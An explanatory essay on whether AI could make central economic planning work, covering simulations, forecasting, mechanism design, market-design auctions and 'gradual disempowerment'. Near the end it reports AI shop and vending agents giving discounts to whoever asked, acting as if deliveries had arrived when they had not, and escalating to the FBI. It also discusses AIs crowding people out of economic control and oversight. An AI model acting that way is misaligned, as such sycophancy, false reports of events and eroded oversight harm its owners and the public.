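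On a standard survey of social attitudes, the simulations matched 72.8 per cent of people's answers. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated 79.5 per cent of their own answers. Simulations given only demographic facts, such as age and race, scored 60.4 per cent, barely above the 59.3 per cent from always guessing the most common answer. So the interviews and surveys captured a great deal about individuals, and did so cheaply. Each participant received $60 for the interview and the first round of tests. At that rate, interviewing every adult in the United States would cost roughly $16 billion, which a national planner could easily afford.

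The simulations did worse in the economic games, where players decided, for example, how much money to give to a stranger or contribute to a common pot. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations given full interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average, slightly worse than predicting the average choice for everyone (0.28). Participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. The simulated players behaved too much like people who care only about their earnings, and the extra personal information did not correct this. The games were the only part of the study in which people's choices affected how much money anyone received, so they are a better guide than the attitude survey to how well such simulations would predict economic behaviour.

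Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a harder test. They built "digital twins", models that were each given one person's answers to more than 500 questions, and invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The twins predicted people's new answers with an accuracy of 0.748, on a scale where random answers scored 0.629. A model given only demographic facts scored 0.746, and one given no information about the person scored 0.734. Across people, the twins' answers correlated only weakly with those of the people they modelled (r = 0.20), about as strongly as height correlates with intelligence.

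The results probably differ because of both the questions and the models. Park and colleagues mainly tested attitudes, which the interviews and surveys had touched on in many ways, and they used a stronger model. They also found that with full interviews and surveys the simulations resembled the actual person more than a generic American, the opposite of one fault that Peng and colleagues had reported. But *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026), which reanalyses an earlier set of twins, cautions that success on past questions doesn't show that twins can succeed on new ones. The models' training data may also have included descriptions of classic experiments.

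A planner who orders shoes for a city doesn't need to know who will buy which pair. Errors about individuals cancel out in the total if they point in different directions. The twins' errors only partly cancelled. Their average answer was off by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues estimate is about as accurate as asking ten people. Park and colleagues' best simulations were off by about half as much, which by the same rough estimate is as accurate as asking forty. If so, a planner would often do better to ask forty people. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) presents a similar view of its simulated consumers, which it uses within a survey method and checks against official figures.

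### Predicting events

AI has improved faster at forecasting public events. In ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters estimate the probability of events whose outcomes nobody knows when the forecasts are due. According to Epoch AI, some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and others from databases, including economic and financial ones. In July 2026 the institute reported, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several AI systems were about as accurate as superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records.

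Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the matter, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024. Other contests compare AI with people who are still competing. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly sets a team of the ten best AI forecasters against ten professionals. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the AI team trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer. The last gap could easily be due to chance. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026, and that other AIs came second and fifth. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models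 could not compete with the best human forecasters, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* he says he now thinks they are close.

These contests are better evidence than studies that test AI on past events. *AI forecasting in 2026* argues that such studies are hard to trust because information about the outcome can leak into what the model reads.

For the market questions, ForecastBench gives entrants the current betting price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) counted 527 forecasters by August 2026 and found that, after allowing for the number tested, none had beaten the price they were given. Of those with enough settled questions to judge, 442 had done worse. Good Judgment suspects, in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, that entrants look up live market prices when they submit. Some AI companies make money by betting against these markets. One, FutureSearch, had gained 6 per cent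 on $100,000 in about three months, but winners are more likely than losers to make the news. If the best forecasts rely on prices, a planner that abolished markets would lose one of its best sources of information.

The questions also differ from most of those a planner has to answer. A model can read a great deal about whether a state will restrict data centres, but there are no news reports about how many 8-millimetre screws a factory in Omsk will need in March, so the planner has to ask the factory.

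### One message or a conversation

People know far more than they could ever send to an AI that asked them. In *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction* (2013), Dobzinski, Nisan and Oren expressed Hayek's point mathematically. They compared systems in which everyone sends one message to a planner, who then decides, with systems in which messages go back and forth.

Suppose a million people need homes, there are a million flats, and a planner wants to house as many people as possible. Each person would accept some flats and not others, and only she knows which. If everyone sends the planner one short message, such as the number of an acceptable flat, many people may name the same one. The planner would then need to know their other options, but when they wrote, people couldn't tell which options would matter. Dobzinski and colleagues proved that short messages can't avoid this problem in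 the worst case. For *n* people, the best guarantee falls short of the ideal by a factor of about the square root of *n*, even if people choose at random what to report. With a million people, the planner might house only about a thousand even though everyone could have been housed (leaving out constant factors here and below).

A few rounds of conversation make an enormous difference. In their procedure every flat starts with a price of zero, and then:

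1. Everyone without a flat names one that suits her best at current prices, choosing at random if there are several.
2. Each flat that somebody named goes to one of the people who named it, replacing any earlier holder, and its price rises a little.
3. People who still have no flat, or have just lost one, try again.

This procedure gets as close to the ideal as the planner likes, and the number of rounds it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of people, *n*. Another procedure guarantees a result within a factor of *n*^(1/(*k*+1)) of the ideal after *k* rounds. For a million people, that factor is 1,000 after one round, 100 after two and 10 after five.

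A full list of acceptable flats is exponentially longer than a short message, but in this example a modern planner could demand everyone's full list. Each list is a million yes-or-no answers, which take up 125 kilobytes, and all the lists together would fit on a laptop.

That stops working when the value of one good depends on which others a person has. A hundred goods form more than 10³⁰ possible bundles, and nobody can list a value for each. Dobzinski and colleagues studied buyers for whom a bundle is never worth more than its parts separately, as with two umbrellas. Even for these buyers, no one-shot system can guarantee more than about the best possible total value divided by the fourth root of the number of goods, unless the messages are exponentially long. With 10,000 goods, that could mean a tenth of the best possible value, whereas an interactive system can guarantee half. If buyers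 can have any tastes, even an interactive system may need exponentially many messages. This limit applies to markets as much as to planners.

The result does not apply to an AI that converses with everyone, because it covers only planners who collect reports once and then decide. Dobzinski and colleagues note that a planner who interacts with people, as Lange's board did, can pass on information as well as a market can. Language models make such a planner easier to imagine, since an AI can hold millions of conversations at once and ask each person only what it still needs to know. But it would have to act rather like an auctioneer, and the first procedure uses prices to decide which questions are worth asking.

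A planner that can predict what people want could need fewer rounds of questions. Dobzinski and colleagues cite a result that one round of separate bids for each good achieves at least half the best total value on average, if each buyer's tastes are independent of everyone else's and all participants know how likely various tastes are. But tastes and needs are often correlated, as when a heatwave makes everyone want a fan, and no such guarantee covers every case of that kind. All these theorems also assume that people can answer the planner's questions and that they tell the truth.

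### Why a factory hides its capacity

Soviet planners set each factory an output target and paid managers a bonus for reaching it. They usually set the target by adding a little to what the factory had produced the year before. Imagine a tractor factory with a target of 100 that could make 130. If it makes 130 this year, it will have to make more than 130 next year to earn the same bonus. Economists call this the ratchet effect, because targets go up easily and seldom come down. A sensible manager therefore makes 103, asks for extra steel and says his machines are old. He also keeps a reserve for the months when the steel doesn't arrive.

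In the 1970s Soviet officials experimented with a cleverer bonus, which the American economist Martin Weitzman analysed in 1976. The factory chooses its own target. It earns, say, 2 points for every tractor it promises above 100 and 1 point for every tractor it makes beyond the promise, but loses 3 points for every tractor it falls short. A factory that makes 130 tractors earns 60 points if it promised 130, but only 40 if it promised 110 or 150. The factory therefore earns the largest bonus in a single year by promising what it can actually make.

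But if the planner starts counting from 130 instead of 100 the year after, the honest factory earns nothing for the same output. A factory that had promised and made 110, then 120, then 130 would earn 20 points each year, the same 60 in total, while doing less work and keeping a reserve along the way.

AI would make lying harder. An AI could replace the many controllers Hayek thought necessary by comparing every factory's electricity use, deliveries and machine hours with those of similar factories. Large reserves would then be difficult to hide. But factories could also use AI to work out which figures the planner checks and make those look right. An AI planner that kept every record would also make the ratchet worse, because a manager who had once shown what his factory could do could not hope the planner would overlook it.

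### Making honesty pay

A planner can also set rules under which people do best by telling the truth, whatever others report. The economist William Vickrey described an auction of this kind in 1961, and Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves generalised the idea in the early 1970s. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, the planner asks what each participant would gain from every outcome, picks the outcome with the largest total gain, and charges each participant the total loss its presence causes the others.

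Suppose a planner has two cranes to lend for a month:

| | Value of one crane | Value of both cranes |
|---|---|---|
| Shipyard | 0 | 10 |
| Bridge builder | 6 | 6 |
| Warehouse builder | 7 | 7 |

The best plan gives one crane each to the bridge builder and the warehouse builder, for a total gain of 13, because the shipyard would gain only 10 from having both. Without the bridge builder, the best plan would give both cranes to the shipyard, and the others would gain 10. With the bridge builder, they gain 7, so the bridge builder pays the difference of 3. By the same reasoning, the warehouse builder pays 4.

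The bridge builder's payment doesn't depend on its own report, so long as it gets the crane. If it claims a value of 9, it still pays 3. If it claims 2, the shipyard gets both cranes and the bridge builder misses out on a profit of 3. If a crane were really worth only 2 to the bridge builder and it claimed 6, it would get the crane for 3 and lose 1. In general, no participant can gain by misreporting, because each one's profit equals the total value for everybody minus an amount it cannot influence. Each participant therefore wants the planner to find the plan with the highest true total, which requires truthful reports.

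The rule can also get factories to reveal costs they would otherwise hide. If one factory can fill an order at a cost of 40 and the next cheapest at 55, the planner gives the order to the cheaper factory and pays it 55. That factory gains nothing by exaggerating its cost, and it loses the order if it claims more than 55. To get an honest report, the planner pays 15 more than the factory's cost.

Economists admire the rule, but it has several weaknesses that would matter to a planner. Participants can collude. If the two builders both claim that a crane is worth 10, each gets one and pays nothing, even if a crane is worth only 3 to each of them and the shipyard needs both cranes. A single firm could do the same by registering as two bidders, which would be easy when software submits the bids.

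The payments need not balance either. If a machine is worth 4 to its owner and 9 to a buyer, the rule charges the buyer 4 and pays the owner 9, so someone else has to provide the missing 5. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when neither side knows the other's value, no rule can in general guarantee every worthwhile trade, leave both sides free to refuse, and avoid a subsidy. This limit applies to markets too, but a planner has more ways around it because it can fund the subsidy with taxes or forbid people to refuse.

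The rule also requires the planner to find the best plan exactly. If the computer finds a plan that is only close to the best, a participant may gain by lying, because a false report can steer the computer to a plan that suits that participant better. Participants must also report a value for every possible bundle, which again makes their messages exponentially long. Exchanging messages over several rounds could shorten the reports, but Dobzinski and colleagues left open whether a few rounds could guarantee both honesty and a good result in their setting with bundles.

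Finally, the ratchet effect returns when the same participants deal with the planner every year. A factory with a cost of 40 will report it truthfully only if it trusts the planner not to offer a price of only 41 next time. A planner could bind itself by publishing its rules and program, but a government that controls the planner can change both.

Above all, the rule works only if participants mind paying. The manager of a state factory who bids with the state's money loses nothing when he pays 3 for a crane worth 2, particularly if the ministry covers his losses. For the rule to work, he has to keep some of the profits and bear some of the losses, as an owner would. Mises made much the same objection to trade between state syndicates.

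## Could a planner do without market prices and competing entrepreneurs?

Austrian economists argue that prices come from owners who bid against each other and bear the loss if they are wrong. In their view, a planner that ended the bidding would have no prices to collect, however good its sensors were. This objection goes further than the complaint that a state manager spends other people's money carelessly.

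### Prices as a product of rivalry

The American economist Don Lavoie revived the calculation argument in this form in 1985, in *Rivalry and Central Planning*. He used "rivalry" to mean competition for the same resources between people with incompatible plans. Suppose a baker and a dentist both want an empty building. Each offers rent based on what he expects to earn there, so the resulting rent reflects both men's guesses about the future. If a planner owns the building and assigns it, nobody makes these offers. The planner could ask both men what they would have paid, but neither has much reason to answer carefully, because he will never have to pay that amount.

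Boettke, Candela and Truitt defend Lavoie's version in *The Socialist Calculation Debate*. The cost of using the building as a bakery is whatever it could have earned in its best other use, and that changes whenever somebody thinks of a new use. Managers therefore have to rediscover costs each day. Boettke and his co-authors conclude that much of the knowledge a planner needs arises only through trading. In *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, Boettke and Candela (2023) had made the same case against "technosocialism", socialism run with advanced computing, arguing that better computing cannot replace discovery through competition.

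Competition also corrects mistakes. A profit shows a firm that it has moved resources to where buyers value them more. A firm that keeps making losses runs out of money and can no longer bid for steel or staff, even if its managers still believe in what they are doing. An AI planner might make fewer mistakes than any firm, but Boettke and colleagues object that it would have no comparable way to notice the ones it made.

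How much a planner needs market prices and competing entrepreneurs depends on how fast things change. Samothrakis, who designed the planner that revises its plan every night, argues that most people share the same top priorities, such as food, shelter and electricity, and that machine learning can forecast demand where habits change slowly. Boettke and colleagues reply that people who all want shelter still disagree about whether a dishwasher matters more than cupboard space, and that people who want to communicate now buy smartphones instead of landlines. Samothrakis is probably right about flour and electricity, but the Austrian argument is much stronger for products and methods that nobody has tried yet.

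### Shadow prices and experiments

In *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate*, Dapprich and Greenwood (2024) reply to Boettke and Candela by dividing the planner's problem into finding out which final goods people should have (the demand side) and choosing how to make them (the supply side). Mises thought planners would fail on the supply side alone, because they would lack market prices, which he called "aids to the mind". Dapprich and Greenwood argue that planning might come to perform the same function as prices, and that the Austrian case depends more on the limits of computers than its defenders admit.

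Shadow prices, which come out of the plan itself, are an aid of this kind as long as the planner knows the possible methods and what the products are worth. In the plan for tractors and pumps, the shadow price was 2 points for a machine-hour and 1 point for a tonne of steel. An engineer believes she can use a machine-hour and a tonne of steel to make a milking machine worth 4 points. The inputs are worth 3 points, so if she is right, the planner should let her go ahead. But her colleagues think farmers would value the machine at only 2 points. The shadow prices can't settle this disagreement about the machine's value, because they only value the inputs.

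In a market, the engineer could buy the inputs for 3 and find out whether she was right, ending up 1 richer or 1 poorer. If enough people shared her opinion, their bids would raise the price of steel before anybody had sold a milking machine. Market prices therefore include guesses about products that do not exist yet, while a shadow price includes such a guess only if the planner has accepted it.

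The planner could also let her build ten machines and see what happens. It could absorb the loss of ten tonnes of steel at least as easily as she could. This is a good answer to the claim that a planner can't learn anything new. APG accepts that an AI could experiment, but asks who would decide which ideas to test, which to expand and which to abandon. In a market, millions of companies, investors and customers make those decisions, and an inventor whom one investor turns down can try another.

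A planner could imitate some of this variety. It might reserve a tenth of the steel for ideas it expects to fail, and allocate that share by lottery or to engineers with good records. Stopping failed projects may be harder than starting promising ones. A planner that judges its own experiments can always find a reason to continue them, because they run out of money only if the planner decides they should.

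To judge the experiments, the planner also needs to know how much people want the results. Cockshott and Cottrell would give workers certificates for the hours they work, which they could spend in shops. Boettke and colleagues object that every good would then have two prices, the hours it took to make and the hours shoppers will give up for it, and that the two would be equal only by coincidence. But the gap is useful. If shoppers give up twelve hours for a coat that took eight to make, the planner should probably make more coats.

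Their other, better objection is that an hour of labour is not a constant unit, because what it produces depends on how much of the good the economy is making. Mises's point that labour hours ignore scarce materials also applies. A planner could deal with much of both problems by comparing shop prices with shadow prices instead of hours. That would require a market for consumer goods, but Mises had always accepted that a socialist economy could have one.

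### An auction without profit

The American charity Feeding America offers evidence on whether prices can work when nobody makes a profit. It distributes donated food to more than 200 food banks. Until 2005, its head office ranked them by need and offered each truckload to the food bank at the top of the list. According to The Week's *What happens when America's Soviet-style food banks embrace free-market economics?*, head office took a refusal as a sign that a food bank needed less, and moved it down the list. Food banks therefore accepted food they already had too much of, and a lot of it rotted. Head office knew little about what each food bank was getting from local donors.

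The economist Canice Prendergast (2017) belonged to the group that designed a replacement, called the Choice System. Another member, who had run a food bank in Michigan for many years, told him near the start: "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." Conversable Economist's *How Food Banks Use Markets* (2017) and Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025) describe how the system works:

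1. Feeding America gives each food bank an artificial currency called shares, in proportion to the same measure of need that head office used before.
2. Twice a day on weekdays, food banks submit sealed bids for truckloads of food.
3. The highest bidder gets the truckload.
4. Each day, Feeding America redistributes the shares among the food banks.

A food bank with plenty of local bread can now ignore bread and save its shares for something else without seeming less needy. According to an account that FEE quotes, 97 per cent of food banks had won at least one load within half a year.

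Prendergast (2022), in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, found that food banks chose very different food from what they had received before. Small food banks obtained 72 per cent more pounds of food per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition. He estimates that the new allocation made the food 21 per cent more valuable, a gain of $115 million a year, and that food banks saved another $16 million a year by getting food from nearer sources. Food donations also rose by more than 100 million pounds, but this compares donations before and after the change, so other causes may have contributed. Prendergast also helped design the system he was assessing.

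The auction shows that prices can be useful even when bidders don't make a private profit. Bidders do need to care about what they are buying, and they need a budget that nobody will top up. A director who overpays for pasta has fewer shares left for cereal, and his clients go without. The manager of a state factory isn't spending his own money either, but if his ministry covers his losses, overpaying for one thing doesn't leave him with less to spend on others.

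The auction, however, is weaker evidence against Mises than it looks. Donated food is a finished good, and Mises's argument was about the means of production. Feeding America doesn't have to decide whether to build a cannery or which of two ways of making pasta wastes less steel. And the improvement came from taking decisions away from head office, which still decided only how many shares each food bank should have. Works in Progress' *How market design can feed the poor* reports no other known successful auction with artificial money, so it is hard to say how well the idea would work elsewhere.

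### Play money for machines

Extending the auction to machines and factories raises a new difficulty. Feeding America sets each food bank's bidding allowance according to need, so a food bank that bids badly this month gets the same allowance next month. That is sensible for food, but if every factory received a fixed allowance to bid for steel, the worst factories would keep using steel indefinitely. The planner would have to give bigger budgets to the factories that used them well, and successful managers would then start to resemble capitalists.

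Boettke and colleagues describe a way around this that Pranab Bardhan and John Roemer proposed in 1992. The state would keep ownership of capital. Every citizen would receive the same number of vouchers, called clamshells, to spend on shares in investment funds. People could swap one fund for another but could not sell their shares for money. Banks would run the funds and trade shares in individual companies, dropping companies that did badly. Company shares would therefore have prices, but a small class of rich families could not buy up the companies. Boettke and colleagues think the proposal draws an arbitrary line between trading and planning. It would replace central planning of investment with a stock market in which shareholders are more equal.

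An AI planner could replace the human bidders as well. Suppose it creates ten thousand AI agents, gives each an equal budget of play money, and has them bid for steel, machines and buildings. If the agents trade only inside a simulation, their bids can reflect only the data and models the planner put in. The simulation might be a good way to calculate shadow prices, but it would not show whether farmers want milking machines.

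The planner could instead let the agents bid for real steel, build machines with it and sell them to farmers. Agents that earned more than they spent would have more to spend the following year, and agents that ran out of money would lose their factories. Their bids would then be informative for the reasons Lavoie gave, with little need for any human to get rich, because each agent would act on its own guess and lose control over resources if the guess was wrong.

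This version answers most of the Austrian argument, but by bringing back the market. The planner would own all the steel but wouldn't decide where any of it went. It would also have to resist rescuing an agent whose failing factory employed half a town, since agents that expected to be rescued could bid as carelessly as Soviet managers. And if all ten thousand agents ran the same model on the same data, there would be little rivalry between them.

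### Do the rivals have to be human?

Martinelli argues that central planning is impossible however good AI becomes. He distinguishes three levels of agency. An active agent, such as a speed camera, performs a fixed action when a fixed condition is met. A reactive agent, such as a chess program, works out how to reach a goal that someone else has set. A proactive agent can also set itself new goals, like a person who leaves the office to stroll by a lake. In his view, entrepreneurs must be proactive, but governments and AI systems are only reactive, so a planned economy lacks agents that can find new uses for resources.

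Martinelli's own examples make this doubtful. When an entrepreneur decides to import copper, shipping traffic in the Suez Canal suddenly matters to him, although nothing in his surroundings had made it matter before. But Martinelli also says that the entrepreneur's general aim is profit, and that buying copper is a "proxy" goal he created to pursue it. An AI agent told to make a profit could settle on copper in the same way. Martinelli would answer that the agent's ultimate goal still came from its developers. That may be true, but the agent's bid would raise the price of copper just as much as a person's, wherever its goal came from.

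Martinelli's conclusion depends on an assumption he makes in a footnote, that an AI with general intelligence like a person's is impossible in principle. Without that assumption, he has shown only that planning needs a better AI than the ones he describes. Another footnote considers a dictator who makes every economic decision. A dictator is human and can set new goals, so on Martinelli's account he ought to be able to plan the economy. Martinelli replies that no single mind could manage the whole economy and that several entrepreneurs are needed. His argument then depends on the number of decision-makers rather than on their being human.

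The version Boettke and colleagues defend depends less on a special human faculty. They compare entrepreneurs to someone doing a jigsaw puzzle, who can't describe the missing piece but knows it when she sees it. An economy misses more opportunities when fewer people are free to act on what they notice. They think companies might soon have computing power similar to a planner's, and they argue that many companies using AI would always draw on more knowledge than one planning board using it. "Always" is too strong, because a planner could give its local systems a lot of freedom. Still, most of their objections would apply to a single AI planner but not to an economy of competing AI agents with different owners.

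Lavoie's favourite comparison also suggests that rivalry matters more than private profit. He likened entrepreneurs to scientists, who pursue conflicting ideas and discover things no committee could have planned. Scientists mostly compete for recognition and don't sell their theories. Universities still pay for equipment and staff, as Boettke and colleagues point out, but other scientists, not paying customers, decide which theory wins.

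### What should the plan aim at?

A planner that had solved all these problems would still need a ranking of outcomes. In the tractor example, a tractor was worth 5 points and a pump 3, and the best plan was 20 tractors and 60 pumps. If a pump is worth 2 points instead, the best plan is 50 tractors and no pumps. Thirty tonnes of steel are left over, so the shadow price of steel falls from 1 to zero. Both plans are optimal for the points given, but somebody has to choose the points, and that person's choice can leave people who need pumps without any.

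Voting does not always produce a ranking. Suppose three citizens rank three uses for the same money:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Hospitals | Housing | Railways |
| Ben | Housing | Railways | Hospitals |
| Carla | Railways | Hospitals | Housing |

Suppose that, of three people, two prefer hospitals to housing, two prefer housing to railways, and two prefer railways to hospitals. Whatever the planner chooses, a majority would rather have something else. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that any method of combining people's rankings of three or more options that always gives a consistent result must sometimes override a unanimous preference, or let the choice between two options depend on opinions about a third, or let one person decide everything. A planner can avoid this result by asking how strongly people want things, but it then has to compare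 one person's strength of feeling with another's, and everyone has a reason to exaggerate.

Markets avoid the vote, but they aren't impartial either. If a pensioner can spare 20 euros to heat her bedroom and a neighbour will pay 40 to heat his swimming pool, the gas goes to the pool. We learn from this who has more money, but perhaps nothing about who needs the gas more. If the pensioner were richer, the price and the allocation might both be different, even though everyone's needs were the same. Feeding America dealt with this by first setting each food bank's budget.

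Austrian economists would reply that a market has no overall aim and doesn't need one. Martinelli denies that there is anything for a market to optimise. Having no overall aim is an advantage, because Anna, Ben and Carla can trade without ever agreeing about railways. But whose wants count for most still depends on the existing distribution of wealth. A plan needs explicit weights for people's wants, which lets people argue about them but also gives a lot of power to whoever sets them.

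### Max, a planner that corrects prices

In *Max*, the law professor Edward Parson (2020) looks for a design between a market and a plan. He imagines Max, an AI with unlimited computing power, running production for the good of everyone. People still work, choose what to buy and live within a budget, and firms still exist. He considers three versions.

Quantity Max tells each firm what it will receive and what it must deliver. Parson rejects this because managers would still have private information and their own interests, so they could cut quality or mistreat workers wherever Max didn't monitor them. Price Max sets every price and lets firms decide the rest, so managers gain by saving materials and improving products. But to find the right prices, Max has to gather all the information that buyers and sellers would have revealed by bargaining, and it would often arrive at the market price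 anyway.

Parson therefore prefers Pigovian Max, named after Arthur Pigou, the British economist who proposed taxing activities that harm third parties. Buyers and sellers agree on a price, and Max adds a tax or subsidy for the effects on everyone else. Suppose a power station would pay up to 100 for a load of coal and a mine would accept 60, so together they gain 40 from the sale. If the smoke does 30 worth of harm, Max adds a tax of 30 and the sale still goes ahead. If the smoke does 50 worth of harm, the tax is 50, no price suits both sides, and the sale doesn't happen. Max would need good estimates of the harm, but it could leave the mine and the power station to judge what the coal is worth to them.

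In this form Max isn't a central planner, since owners still trade and nobody follows a plan. Tupy and Boettke, writing for HumanProgress, criticise Max for overlooking how property, prices and profit generate information. That is a strong objection to Price Max, but Pigovian Max keeps all three, at least at first.

The trouble starts when Parson also has Max tax away the excess profits of firms with market power. An engineer who has just succeeded with milking machines is the only seller for a while, and she charges far more than her costs. Parson concedes that the line between a normal return and an excess one is contested, partly because it depends on how risky the venture was. If Max took her profits and left failed inventors with their losses, few people would take such risks. Parson suggests that Max could reward innovators with prizes or bonuses instead. Max would then have to judge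 what each innovation was worth, as customers do now.

Parson also suggests that Max could collect taxes without discouraging any trade by taking part of the gain from each one. In the coal example, it could take 5 of the 10 that remain after the pollution tax, and the sale would still be worthwhile. But Max would have to know that the power station would pay up to 100 and the mine would accept as little as 60. Both would have a strong reason to hide those figures, because Max would tax them on the difference.

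Max also faces the problem of the ranking, because it has to decide what counts as harm. Parson starts with pollution, then considers a tax on firms that make their workers miserable, and worries that somebody would eventually want Max to tax grumpy people or members of unpopular religions. For environmental damage, he describes a more limited role for Max. A political process sets a ceiling, for example on total pollution, and Max finds the taxes that keep the economy below it at the lowest cost.

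## Would AI take economic decisions away from people?

Parson's Max could operate only after a government had put it in charge, but a factory owner can let an AI agent order tin without anyone's permission. If enough owners did this, people might end up making few economic decisions.

### The displacement argument

The argument that this will happen goes as follows:

1. An AI that predicts people well enough to plan for them also makes better economic decisions than they do.
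2. Owners who delegate decisions to AI earn more than owners who don't, and eventually take over their business.
3. Most decisions therefore pass to AI, although nobody chose that outcome.

An AI that perfectly predicted the purchasing manager at a can factory would order exactly as much tin as she would, mistakes included. To decide better than she does, it has to predict the price of tin and the demand for cans, and know what the factory's owners want. It could do all of that with little understanding of individual people. The weak results of digital twins are therefore not much evidence that people will keep making these decisions.

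The step about competition is stronger. Suppose two factories each sell cans for $100 million a year, at a cost of $95 million. One delegates its purchasing to an AI and saves $2 million, so its profit rises from $5 million to $7 million. It can now cut its prices by 3 per cent and still earn $4 million from selling the same number of cans. If the other factory matches the new price, it earns only $2 million. Its managers may dislike AI purchasing, but every year they go without it they have less money to invest. The pressure is weaker on a monopoly, or on a family firm content with a lower profit.

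*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives further reasons to expect delegation. A company can copy one good AI purchasing agent to a thousand factories, whereas a human manager takes years to train. Employing people also involves minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, and few comparable rules apply to AI. And once people expect AI to take over purchasing, fewer will learn how to do it, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. Delegation would then be hard to reverse, because an owner who wanted a human purchasing manager back might find nobody competent to hire.

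They expect competition to gradually reduce supervision too. If AI agents agree deals within seconds, a factory whose manager approves orders at the end of each day will get whatever tin is left. Its owners must then choose between worse deals and less oversight.

### What has happened inside firms

Companies were taking decisions away from local managers long before modern AI. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, when to bake, which varieties to promote, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig quote its co-founder Debbi Fields: "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan".

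Walmart did something similar on a much larger scale. From 1987 a private satellite network sent head office each shop's sales, item by item. By 1991 the company's Retail Link system generated replenishment orders for each shop and shared the sales data with suppliers. Managers at head office decided what each shop would stock and how much.

Most of these decisions moved from one group of people to another. Walmart's head office still had human managers, and the software at Mrs Fields followed rules that people had written. Amazon went further in the 2010s. Its "Hands off the Wheel" programme gave software much of the forecasting, ordering and price negotiation that its retail managers had done. The owners stayed the same in all three companies.

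None of this shows that the software decided better, but two field studies measured that more directly. In 2018 the economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li published a study of 15 firms that had started using a computerised test to choose among job applicants. New workers stayed about 15 per cent longer after the test came in, and the managers who most often overruled it made the worst hires. In 2020 Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha reported an experiment at a car-parts retailer, where letting staff override the software's stock decisions reduced profits by nearly 6 per cent, though the staff made better decisions than the software for newer products whose sales were still growing.

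That exception is unsurprising, since software has few records of a new product to learn from. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think people's advantage where data are scarce may shrink as AI learns more from fewer examples. The studies also concern narrow decisions that a firm makes repeatedly and can easily score. A firm decides only once whether to build a factory abroad, and it may not know for ten years whether it was right.

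### An AI runs a shop

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had one of them run an entire business, a small shop in its San Francisco office. In this experiment, called Project Vend, the model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with suppliers and customers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention that it failed to make a profit and made some comically bad choices. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the model replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, told customers to send money to an account that did not exist, and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. Later that year, newer models with better tools mostly stopped the losses, but staff could still talk them into bad deals.

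Andon Labs, which ran the shop with Anthropic, also tests models on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business. In the first version, in early 2025, the best model turned $500 into about $2,200 on average, while the one person who tried the task finished with about $840. But every model had some runs that went badly wrong, often because the model acted as if a delivery had arrived when it hadn't. In one run, the model treated the business as closed and, when the $2 daily fee continued, tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime.

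Reliability matters as much as average profit in a manager, so an owner might reasonably refuse to hire one who is excellent on average but occasionally calls the FBI over $2. Most of the models' blunders came from eagerness to please or losing track of events, not from bad arithmetic. But much stronger models have since replaced all the ones tested, so the failures of 2025 are a poor reason to expect that people will keep such jobs.

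### Losing the decision without losing the factory

Suppose a woman owns the can factory and an AI makes every decision in it. She receives the profits and can replace the AI at any time. She no longer makes the decisions, but she still has the right to make them. She would be worse off if she could no longer tell whether the AI was serving her, and worse still if the profits went to somebody else. The displacement argument implies only that she will stop making the decisions.

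Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could also lose the economic decisions they still make. In their view, the economy serves people largely because it depends on their work and spending. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of the United States' national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. People earn money by working, and firms earn that money from them by making what they want. If AI did the work, people would lose their wages. They could then no longer influence the economy through what they buy or by going on strike, and governments funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to their citizens.

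They describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, which they call relative disempowerment, people are richer than today but control a shrinking part of a fast-growing economy, and most activity serves the operations of AI systems. In the more extreme one, absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot afford necessities. Neither outcome requires an AI that tries to seize power or a sudden jump in what AI can do.

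The researcher Tom Davidson criticises the economic part of this argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that if people stop earning wages, income will go to the owners of capital, who are human and can have AIs invest it for them. Even if AIs earned wages, those might fall to the cost of running the AIs, since more computers can always supply more AI workers, and governments could tax whatever was left. Competition rewards owners for letting their AIs maximise profit without consulting them, but not for transferring ownership to the AIs.

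Davidson seems right about this. The case of the two can factories explains why owners would delegate, but not why they would stop being owners. But his reply helps only people who own something. He accepts that economic power could become extremely concentrated, since only a small fraction of people would have large incomes from capital. For someone who has always lived on wages, it may make little difference whether AIs or a few thousand shareholders own the economy.

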